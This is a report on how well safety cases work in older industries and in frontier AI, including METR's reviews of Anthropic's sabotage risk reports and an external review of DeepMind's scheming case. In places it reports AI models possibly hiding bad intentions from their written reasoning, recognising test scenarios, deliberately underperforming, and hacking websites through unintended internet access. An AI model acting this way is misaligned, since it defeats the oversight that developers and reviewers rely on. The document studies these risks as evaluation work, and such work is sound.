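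Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from the accident. According to a page on risk management from the MIT Energy Initiative, safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and the accident report cited their use as a major contributor. But Haddon-Cave also thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind people that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system.

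The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can fail completely without anyone noticing for years. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody holds a public inquiry into an aircraft's safety case unless there has been an accident. The broader record of industries that require safety cases is better evidence of how often they fail.

### Probative value and false assurance

Before the accident, the Nimrod's safety case gave people confidence but little information about the aircraft. The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander examine this problem in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). The probative value of a safety activity is its ability to change someone's belief about whether the system is safe. An activity has no probative value if it would produce the same reassuring result whether the system was safe or dangerous.

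Alder's two monitoring drills differ in exactly this way. Suppose the chief executive starts out thinking that the monitoring is as likely to work as not. If staff know about a drill in advance, they might pass it 95% of the time when the monitoring works and 90% of the time when it doesn't. A pass should then raise her confidence from 50% to only 51%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

If the drill takes place at night without warning, the chance of passing with bad monitoring might fall to 20%. A pass should then raise her confidence to 83%. But the reports of the announced and unannounced drills would look much the same, with a date, a scenario and the word "passed". If the announced drill leaves her 80% confident, she is 29 percentage points more confident than the result justifies.

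AI developers face this problem when they argue that a model is behaving well because their monitoring has found nothing serious. The lack of findings is good evidence only if the monitoring would have detected serious misbehavior. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

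In the same report, according to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in a safeguard that it had not noticed for eleven months. The rating still did not rise above "low", but during those months anyone who relied on the earlier assessment had more confidence in the safeguard than the evidence justified. Periodic reports help because a company that publishes only one assessment, at launch, has less occasion to correct it.

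Safety paperwork can also do harm by taking time and money away from safety work. Habli and colleagues note that the money for a safety case will probably come out of some other safety activity. The MIT page describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and little time making it safe. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae make a similar point in the title of their 2022 paper, *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*. If Alder's engineer spends three weeks describing how staff will respond to night-time alerts, the company may feel it has dealt with the alerts, even though the engineer could have spent those weeks building the automatic suspension.

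### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The usual way to catch mistakes in a safety case is to give it to someone who wants to find them. Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports several times, and METR has published enough about the process to show what a reviewer can catch.

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It argued in summer 2025 that there was very little risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw the unredacted report, the internal review and samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the model's goals. It could also question Anthropic's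 staff, and it sent the company a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on.

One item on the checklist led to the most useful finding. Anthropic's argument relied partly on being able to see bad intentions in the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. If training had penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to keep the intentions but leave them out of its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning, and it seems to have believed this. It looked into the question further only because METR asked for details, and it found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

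METR also questioned Anthropic's use of the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that the model could not reliably carry out complicated plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence at all, because a capable model can also be easy to manipulate. Leveson warns about this kind of mistake. Someone looking for reasons to think a model is harmless can easily treat one of its defects as reassuring.

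In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement concerned the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations meant to reveal whether the model had dangerous goals. METR thought the model could probably recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and that Anthropic had not investigated how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it might have missed more. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

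The review also found that Anthropic's 2026 report left out an assumption from its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Anthropic had written in 2025 that its conclusion depended on this assumption, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report's argument about sabotage at other companies still needed a condition like this. A reader who saw only the new report would probably not have noticed the omission.

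METR's most critical review covers the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

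METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company arrived at that answer. Three people had initially said that replacement within three months was likely, and two had said that it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers, but not the 11 whose answers were reassuring. It said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put them under strong pressure. But some of the 11 might also have misunderstood the threshold.

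One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR proposed correcting the result to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Even 15 clear answers could not have shown that the risk was very low, because "below 50%" was the lowest option on the form. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who thought there was none. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

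METR found the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. By then, Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. Nobody deciding in February whether to release the model had this evidence. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report.

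The published reviews record how many issues disappeared after Anthropic revised its reports.

| Anthropic document | Time from the start of METR's review to publication | Change in the issues METR listed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 10 weeks | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, and minor ones from 17 to 9. |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 4 weeks | Revision removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. |
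| Section on automated research, 2026 | 9 weeks | METR expected revision to remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue. |

These numbers show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but fewer issues don't necessarily mean a safer model. For example, correcting the survey result removed a significant issue without adding any information about what Opus 4.6 could do. METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions of the 2026 sabotage report, and recommends that people read the original. Outsiders can therefore see how good Anthropic's reasoning was before anyone helped with it, which they couldn't do from the final report alone.

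### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Stephen Barrett, who led the attempt to put numbers on the inability template, also led a review by people much further removed from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise they worked from public documents.

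The argument has a simple structure.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the reviewers concentrated on whether the premises were true. One premise was that causing severe harm would require exceptional stealth, which Google DeepMind supported by claiming that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing such harm. It labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat model or worked examples, saying that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging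 the company.

They then looked for cases in which someone had done great harm under ordinary oversight and without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one change got past the normal checks.

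The examples are good but don't settle the matter. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had adopted for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents. A faulty update can look innocent to a colleague because its author is innocent, but a scheming model would need some stealth to make deliberate sabotage look like a mistake. Still, the CrowdStrike incident suggests that a model may need much less stealth than the best humans have, and Google DeepMind's argument depends on it needing that much.

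The second premise rested on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues judged how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at the tasks tested, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that it lacks these abilities in actual use. The model might have performed below its ability on purpose, and in use it might have tools or accumulated information that it lacked in the tests.

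Several gaps concerned the scope of the case. It did not define severe harm. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant use by one research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. It also did not specify whether the safety claim applied to the language model alone or to the model with its tools and memory. Alder's safety case would have the same problem if it left out the words "on Alder's own service". A chief executive could accept the case for one use and later find that staff had relied on it for another.

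The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They judged it by the standards for a real deployment decision, which may be too harsh for a research paper, since research can reasonably leave out things that such a decision requires. They also praised it for being clearer about its structure and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model, and that clarity made it much easier to criticise.

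Barrett and colleagues do not report that Google DeepMind revised the case in response to their review. The process had no second round, so Google DeepMind had no formal chance to supply missing evidence or concede a point. The reviewers think closer contact might have saved them a lot of work, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their four person-months listing paths to harm and describing the system themselves.

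The team used Assurance 2.0 and says it helped them find important concerns. But Robin Bloomfield, a team member, co-designed the method, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps than that they need Assurance 2.0 to find them.

### What outside reviewers cannot correct

Reviewers can only examine what they know about. In 2025, METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models. For many other claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and its methods would not have been reliable against a developer trying to deceive it.

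The survey of 16 employees shows how much a little more access can matter. In its March 2026 review, METR criticised the follow-up but still wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. Anthropic then supplied further details for the later review, and METR learned from them that one of the five had not changed to a negative answer. METR found the error because it had better information about the same survey, not because it had become more sceptical or more skilled.

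The public also can't judge some of the evidence that outside reviewers rely on. METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections to the Opus 4.6 report because of information that Anthropic shared privately. In one private exchange, Anthropic said that an experiment cited in its report had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered mistakes, and a reader couldn't have reached either conclusion from Anthropic's report alone.

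Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews in 2026. It did not use this right, and the only edit it obtained made the description of one minor issue vaguer. A veto would have attracted attention, because METR could tell people throughout that it was conducting a review. But if developers generally have this right, published reviews may be more favourable than reviews as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several companies, improved on this because the companies could not block the industry-wide report. However, METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

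Someone also has to request the review. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The trust is meant to be independent of the company's management. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested a review of the August report. Outsiders without inside access can still comment on what a company publishes and recommend changes, but they can do little more. MCNAIR examined how Anthropic had assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could substitute for expert researchers in making chemical or biological weapons. As far as the group knew, the company had introduced no new automated test of this ability since May. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with outsiders on new tests and to commission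 independent assessments.

Even a reviewer with full access may share the writer's assumptions. In its sabotage reports, Anthropic argues that the overall risk is low because the risk from each of eight or nine paths is low. METR accepted this reasoning as sufficient in both 2025 and 2026 and directed its criticism at individual paths. Mowshowitz rejects similar reasoning in the August report. He thinks the paths focus too much on deliberate sabotage and leave out the possibility that a model does great damage while pursuing some other goal, and he cites the breach by OpenAI's agents as an example. Barrett's team likewise warned that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming. These objections don't prove that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6, but they concern omissions that a reviewer who thinks in the same categories as the writer is likely to accept.

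As with threat lists, Alder could reduce this problem by choosing reviewers from different fields and having each make a list before reading the safety case. It would still have to give them the test logs, let them speak to staff privately and agree in advance not to block their findings. The reviewers could then correct much of the document, but the chief executive could still misunderstand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that a decision-maker write down what she understands about the system and the argument, what she doesn't, and whether the gaps matter. Others could then test her by asking her to explain the case or predict what would undermine it. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

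## What industries that require safety cases have learned about their effect

British nuclear operators have had to write safety cases since 1965, and railways, offshore oil companies and suppliers of military equipment followed in the 1990s. The accident records of these industries are the obvious place to look for evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

### Accident records after safety cases became compulsory

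In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which resulted in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Cullen thought an operator should write a safety case mainly to assure itself that it had dealt systematically with the dangers of its own platform, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

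Even a long period without another such disaster would be weak evidence that the regulations worked. Suppose an accident this bad has a 5% chance of happening in any year. If the regulations made no difference, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten years without one (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The regulations also followed an exceptionally bad year, so almost any later period would look like an improvement.

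Gas leaks are much more common than explosions, so they could show a trend sooner, but a fall in leaks would be hard to attribute to safety cases. After Piper Alpha, the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and the disaster had shown every oil company how dangerous a leak could be. Leaks might have become rarer because of safety cases, stricter inspectors, better equipment or managers' fear of another disaster. The regulations applied across the British industry, so there were no similar British platforms without safety cases to compare against.

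*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the experience of six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry searched the literature in early 2011, and two colleagues checked each review. The reviews were quick and could have missed studies. They found that industries had adopted safety cases for reasons other than evidence that they worked. Accidents had often prompted the change, and writing down the reasons for believing a system safe seemed obviously better than leaving them unstated.

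For petrochemicals, Sujan and colleagues found little published evidence that safety cases had improved safety. Britain has similar rules for onshore chemical plants, and an evaluation published by the regulator in 2006 found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. However, major accidents at these plants are so rare that an evaluation could easily miss a real improvement. Sujan and colleagues also cite a more favourable study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand, though it is mainly evidence of what people in the sector believe. It suggested that they still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, despite problems in carrying them out.

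According to the review of petrochemicals, it would be difficult to argue that examining hazards could do anything but good. That is probably true, but the paperwork is less obviously beneficial. The reports often run to several hundred pages, and the same review raises the question of whether writing them may sometimes distract staff from running the plant. A company could also hire consultants to produce a standard report and learn very little about its own site.

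It is also hard to tell how much safety cases improved railway safety. Britain introduced them for its railways in 1994, while it was breaking up and privatising the national rail company. Significant train accidents per mile were already declining, and one study found that they continued to decline at a steady rate. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to maintain this trend during the reorganisation, partly because the company that controlled the tracks had to review and approve the train operators' cases, which made the companies cooperate. This may be right, but it assumes that safety would have improved more slowly without safety cases, which nobody can observe.

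Medical infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, could provide a better test. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps between 2005 and 2009, and later asked manufacturers for a form of safety case. With so many reports, a change in their number could show up within a few years, and similar devices without the requirement could serve as a comparison. But when Sujan and colleagues published their review, the agency had released no figures on incidents since it began asking for safety cases.

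### What hospital staff learned and what managers did

The best evidence of what people do with a safety case after writing it, which accident statistics can't show, comes from nine British hospital sites that tried the method between 2011 and 2016. In the Safer Clinical Systems programme, teams of staff wrote safety cases for particular parts of patient care, such as prescribing drugs to emergency patients or handing patients over from the day team to the night team. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 143 interviews, more than 850 hours of observing the teams, and an analysis of the 13 safety cases they produced.

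Each team mapped the path a patient takes, looked for what could go wrong along it, and introduced controls. It then had to argue that the remaining risk was "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this British standard, an organisation has to keep reducing a risk until the expense and effort of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. No regulator was involved, and the main readers were the hospitals' own senior managers.

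People learned from preparing the safety cases. Among the safety cases that gave a count, the median number of hazards was 22. One team listed 99 ways care could fail and concluded that the care needed a radical redesign. A participant said that after years in a hospital there were "still things you didn't realise actually went on". Staff had usually seen only their own part of a patient's path, and following all of it made them talk to colleagues whose work they had misunderstood. The study doesn't show how many hazards the teams missed, or whether another method would have revealed the same ones.

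The response to each problem depended largely on who had the power to fix it. Teams could often do something about poor planning, bad communication or unclear responsibilities, and most sites introduced some controls. They could do much less about staff shortages, incompatible computer systems or delays in sending patients home. Some teams described these problems in their safety cases in the hope that managers would act, and one told its hospital's board directly that its processes were unsafe. At one meeting, staff left some desirable changes out of their notes because they thought them impossible.

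The managers disagreed about what to do with this information. One said that an unsafe system would always become a priority, whatever the pressure on costs. Others gave reasons for not acting:

- Some problems, such as staffing, needed money or cooperation from the wider health service.
- Hazards that had not yet hurt anyone had to compete with those that already had. One manager compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a road crossing.
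- A hospital has hundreds of connected pathways. It could write a safety case for each, but nobody would read them all.
- Boards have a legal duty to act on risks they know about, so a safety case might divert money to one part of the hospital while worse problems elsewhere went unexamined.

The last worry deserves more attention than supporters of safety cases usually give it. In the fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, people judged a cause to be more important when the tree gave it more branches. Similarly, a 43-page safety case may attract money to the pathway it covers. The hospitals would have needed a way to compare risks across pathways, and Liberati and colleagues suggest that a framework for this would help.

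None of the 13 safety cases contained an unambiguous claim, supported by a strong argument, that the care it covered was safe. No team explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. All 13 therefore failed as safety cases by the usual definition. They may still have been useful as accounts of risk, and an honest list of unsolved problems is safer than the assurance in the Nimrod's safety case. Sujan and colleagues had already recommended that hospitals use safety cases to describe their risks before trying to prove them acceptable.

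Nobody knows whether patients became safer. Some teams claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not always support, and Liberati and colleagues could not measure the effect properly because the data on care and its results were too poor. They add that managers might have done more if a regulator had been expecting a response. Sujan and Habli nevertheless argue in an editorial, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023), that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety work. They declare in it that they had both been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team.

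### NASA's search for the benefits

If accident rates can't settle the matter, researchers at least need to know which benefits to look for. NASA commissioned two reports on this from David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. They use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about properties other than safety, such as security. The first report, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), describes twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviews methods for evaluating them. The second, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), concerns their effectiveness. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the seven claims that it extracted:

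1. Assurance cases are successful where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They deal with modern problems of certification, the official approval of a system.
6. They offer a more efficient route to certification than other approaches.
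7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence, meaning that the company took proper care.

None of these is a claim that accidents become rarer. The last three are mainly about getting approval and defending oneself afterwards, which a company could do even with a dangerous system. The first is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can explain any failure by saying the method wasn't suitable there. It becomes testable only if someone defines "suitable" in advance.

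The claims about comprehensiveness, information and responsibility are more relevant to whether decisions improve. Testing them would require comparing safety cases with ordinary management, since Alder might also have learned from a good rota that nobody was responsible for the alerts at night.

According to Habli and colleagues, Rinehart's team relied entirely on existing literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic empirical work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds in-depth interviews with nine more practitioners. But a practitioner who has only worked with safety cases may credit the method with finding problems that any careful engineer would have found. Some reports describe large projects that used safety cases and went well, but Habli and colleagues consider these reports little more than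 detailed anecdotes.

Graydon later derived more testable hypotheses from the NASA work. Each is a claim that one kind of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than some alternative does. Habli and colleagues find this form useful but incomplete, because it leaves out the type of system and the setting. For example, a graphical argument might help a team designing an unfamiliar machine but waste the time of a team updating an old one.

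### How a safety case is supposed to work

Habli and colleagues conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak". They support the method, and Habli also worked on the 2016 review, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They don't think weak evidence means that safety cases are useless. Few safety activities of any kind have good evidence behind them, partly because companies seldom share their data. They think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

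They distinguish between two kinds of theory. A variance theory describes how one thing varies with another. Examples are that companies with safety cases have fewer accidents, or that their engineers are more aware of risk. A process theory explains how the effect comes about. For example, an engineer writing the argument might notice a contradiction and tell the designers, who conclude that the system is less safe than they believed and change it. Most claims about safety cases are variance theories, including the seven from the NASA report.

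A process theory is useful when accidents are rare, because researchers can watch whether engineers find contradictions and whether designers listen to them, rather than wait 50 years to see whether a power station has an accident. They may find that a step works only under certain conditions. Habli and colleagues give the hypothetical example of designers who respond to a contradiction only if they respect the person who found it. In that case, improving the argument would help little until the company put someone more senior in charge.

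Interviews in the hospital study show that the early steps often worked. Staff found hazards, and some of them told their managers. The process mostly broke down where managers lacked the means or the will to act, and better-written arguments would not have fixed a shortage of nurses. A simple comparison of safety before and after would have found no clear effect without showing where the process failed, and might have led the hospitals to abandon the method or send everyone on a course about writing arguments.

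Habli and colleagues also expect the effect to depend on how unfamiliar the system is. They hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but would eventually reduce safety incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. Engineers have built brakes for a long time and already know most of what can go wrong, so they need the argument less. Habli and colleagues also suggest that too much formal mathematics could make matters worse by hiding doubts that are hard to express in symbols.

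Frontier AI is much more like the second example, so its developers have reason to expect more from safety cases than a car manufacturer might. But nobody has tested these hypotheses, and unfamiliarity also makes a good argument harder to write.

### The case for prescriptive standards

Wassyng and colleagues (discussed by Habli and colleagues) argued in 2010 that the effort put into safety cases would be better spent on developing and following detailed standards for each field. They also wanted stronger review and inspection, as in civil engineering. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, can follow established rules instead of inventing a new argument that the bridge is safe.

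Aviation seems to support this view. Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet aircraft have extremely low accident rates. An industry can evidently become very safe without them. But this doesn't show that aviation's standards made flying safe, just as a good record in the nuclear industry wouldn't show that safety cases made it safe. The evidence for standards has much the same gap as the evidence for safety cases. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has a good record but say that little is known about whether software standards work, or even what that would mean.

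The practical argument for standards is stronger, because an inspector can check compliance with a clear rule much faster than she can evaluate a 300-page safety case. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case. Each company also submits a different argument with different evidence, so an understaffed regulator struggles to build expertise. They cite Steinzor, who argued in 2011 that the US petrochemical industry should not adopt the British approach because the American regulator lacked the resources to run it. Any government reviewing safety cases for AI will have the same problem, and will also have to compete with the developers for the few people who understand the models.

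A standard requiring someone to read every alert within ten minutes, checked by unannounced tests, would have exposed the gap behind Alder's unread alert without any argument about low-skilled attackers. But whoever writes such a rule has to know about the danger already. The rule would not have helped against an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking requests, because no alert would have gone off. Detailed standards work best for problems that have happened before, and the most serious dangers from new AI models may have no precedent.

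Regulators can combine fixed requirements with safety cases. The British nuclear regulator publishes detailed principles for what a safety case should contain and guidance on how to apply them, but leaves the argument to operators. It still finds common shortcomings in the cases it receives. An AI regulator could require unannounced drills and independent testers, and ask the developer to argue why these are enough for its model. Developers could follow the fixed requirements before anyone had settled how to write the rest of the argument.

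### Why the evidence may not carry over to frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In the older industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Most proposals for frontier AI start the case once the model is finished, to decide whether it is safe to release. For an aircraft to be considered safe, it must get through tests without crashing, and its engineers must have made careful decisions throughout its design that lowered the chance of a crash.

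They illustrate the difference with the risk that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A safety engineer would first ask whether the developer could eliminate the hazard, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. If there is too much data to do this completely, the developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add safeguards for the requests it still answers. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then has to decide whether to do so. The developer records the reasons for each step so that a later reader can see which options it rejected.

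Starting a safety case late can limit design choices, as it did at Alder. The engineer began with a model that could already break into networks, and all three of her supporting claims concern safeguards around it. If she had started a year earlier, she could have asked whether the model needed to be able to write working attacks. Many customers might have been satisfied with a model that finds flaws and suggests repairs. By the release decision, Alder had already paid for the training, and that option was expensive or impossible.

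Feakins and colleagues also criticize the inability template by Goemans and colleagues. It offers evidence that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They object to another proposal that treats a company's safety culture as relevant mainly to weak systems. They argue that a company probably needs a better culture as its systems become more capable and harder to understand. They also oppose having a separate safety case for each stage of development, because decisions made in training affect how the model behaves in use.

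OpenAI's guidelines on continuing training partly address the objection about finished models. But they don't cover deployment, so on their own they create the kind of separation that Feakins and colleagues warn against.

These differences matter because many AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt the relevant techniques from those industries. They are right, but they don't address another weakness, which is that nuclear operators' use of safety cases doesn't show that the cases made nuclear power safer. An AI developer could copy every technique faithfully and still not know how much benefit to expect. Starting work on hazards earlier may well be worth copying, but because it helps developers find cheaper and better remedies, as Feakins and colleagues argue, and not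 because of any industry's accident record.

The hospital study may be more relevant to AI than the accident records. The hospital teams were new to the method, had trouble deciding where their system ended, and wrote for their own managers, with no regulator demanding changes. Many AI developers are in a similar position, but they have more power over the hazards they find. A hospital can't stop admitting emergency patients while it fixes its prescribing, whereas Alder can postpone a launch or change the product. Alder has less control over attackers who share jailbreaks or companies that leave their servers unprotected.

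How quickly a system changes also affects whether a safety case is worth the effort. The nuclear industry changes slowly compared with the others that Sujan and colleagues reviewed, so an operator can use much of the same safety case for years and correct it as it learns. Alder may replace its model within months. Its engineer will then have to work out which parts of the old argument still apply, because results from the old model may not hold for the new one.

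## Whether the findings change what AI developers decide

Alder's chief executive has more power to act on a finding than the hospital managers had, but her engineer's analysis is worth doing only if some possible result would persuade her to use that power.

### What an analysis is worth before a release

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose the release is worth 5 units to Alder and its customers, where a unit could be a million dollars, and there is a 4% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cost 100 units. Holding the model back is worth nothing. Releasing it is worth slightly more:

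5 − 0.04 × 100 = 1

The engineer offers to do an analysis first. She has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if the model has it, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. The chief executive agrees to cancel the release if she raises an alarm.

| What happens | Probability | Decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw, no alarm | 86.4% | Release | 5 |
| No flaw, false alarm | 9.6% | Cancel | 0 |
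| Flaw, alarm | 2% | Cancel | 0 |
| Flaw, no alarm | 2% | Release | −95 |

The expected value is now 0.864 × 5 − 0.02 × 95 = 2.42, so the analysis is worth 1.42 units. Alder should do it if its cost plus any loss from delay is less than that.

About five out of six alarms would be false (9.6 out of 11.6). A chief executive should still heed the third alarm after cancelling two launches because of false ones, though she will be tempted to overrule it. An alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 4% to 17%, and the release does more harm than good once that probability is above 5%. The expected value would rise to 2.77 if, instead of cancelling, Alder used a delay to repair the flaw, or to establish that there wasn't one, and then released the model for a value of 3 units.

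If she releases the model whatever the engineer finds, the expected value stays at 1 and the analysis adds nothing, however good it is. If she ignores half of the alarms, the analysis adds 0.71. A developer that wants more from its analyses can hire better analysts or act more often on what its current analysts find, and the second may cost less.

Releasing the model after an alarm isn't always a mistake, though. If the chance of a flaw had been 0.5% before the analysis, an alarm would raise it only to about 2.5%, and releasing would still be the better choice. If it had been 20%, an analysis without an alarm would lower it only to 12%, so Alder should hold the model back either way. This analysis can change a sensible decision only if the initial probability is between about 1% and 9%. Before starting, the engineer could ask the chief executive to write down which result would make her postpone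 the release. If none would, the engineer would do more good by fixing the night-time alerts.

A safety case can also make the decision worse. Suppose the true probability of the flaw is 6% and the chief executive's own estimate is about right. Releasing the model has an expected value of −1 unit, so she plans to hold it back. Then she reads a long, confident safety case that would have looked the same whether or not the model had the flaw, and she lowers her estimate to 2%. Release now seems to be worth 3 units, so this false assurance leads her to go ahead at an expected loss of 1 unit. Nobody would be likely to notice the mistake, because 94% of such releases would turn out fine.

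A changed decision counts in favour of structured modelling only if the developer changed it because of good evidence and would not have made the same change anyway.

### Which dangers to test for

A developer's first decision is often which dangers to investigate. METR once modelled the danger of AI agents copying themselves, which it called rogue replication, but much of its more recent work concerns other dangers. It has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and automated research, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

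The threat model could have contributed to this change. Anyone who works through its steps may notice that an agent capable of surviving on rented computers could probably also sabotage its developer from the inside, where it already has computers to run on. But models also became much better at programming in the meantime, which made automated research a more urgent worry for everyone. We can't tell from the order of events which mattered more to METR.

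OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more explicit about the choice of dangers. It gives five criteria for tracking a dangerous capability, which means measuring it and building safeguards against it. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put five others, including autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), into a research group because they did not yet meet the criteria. It removed persuasion from the framework, to handle it instead through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

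OpenAI's capability levels affect which test results can delay a release. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category, which means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, which means the model could create unprecedented routes to severe harm.

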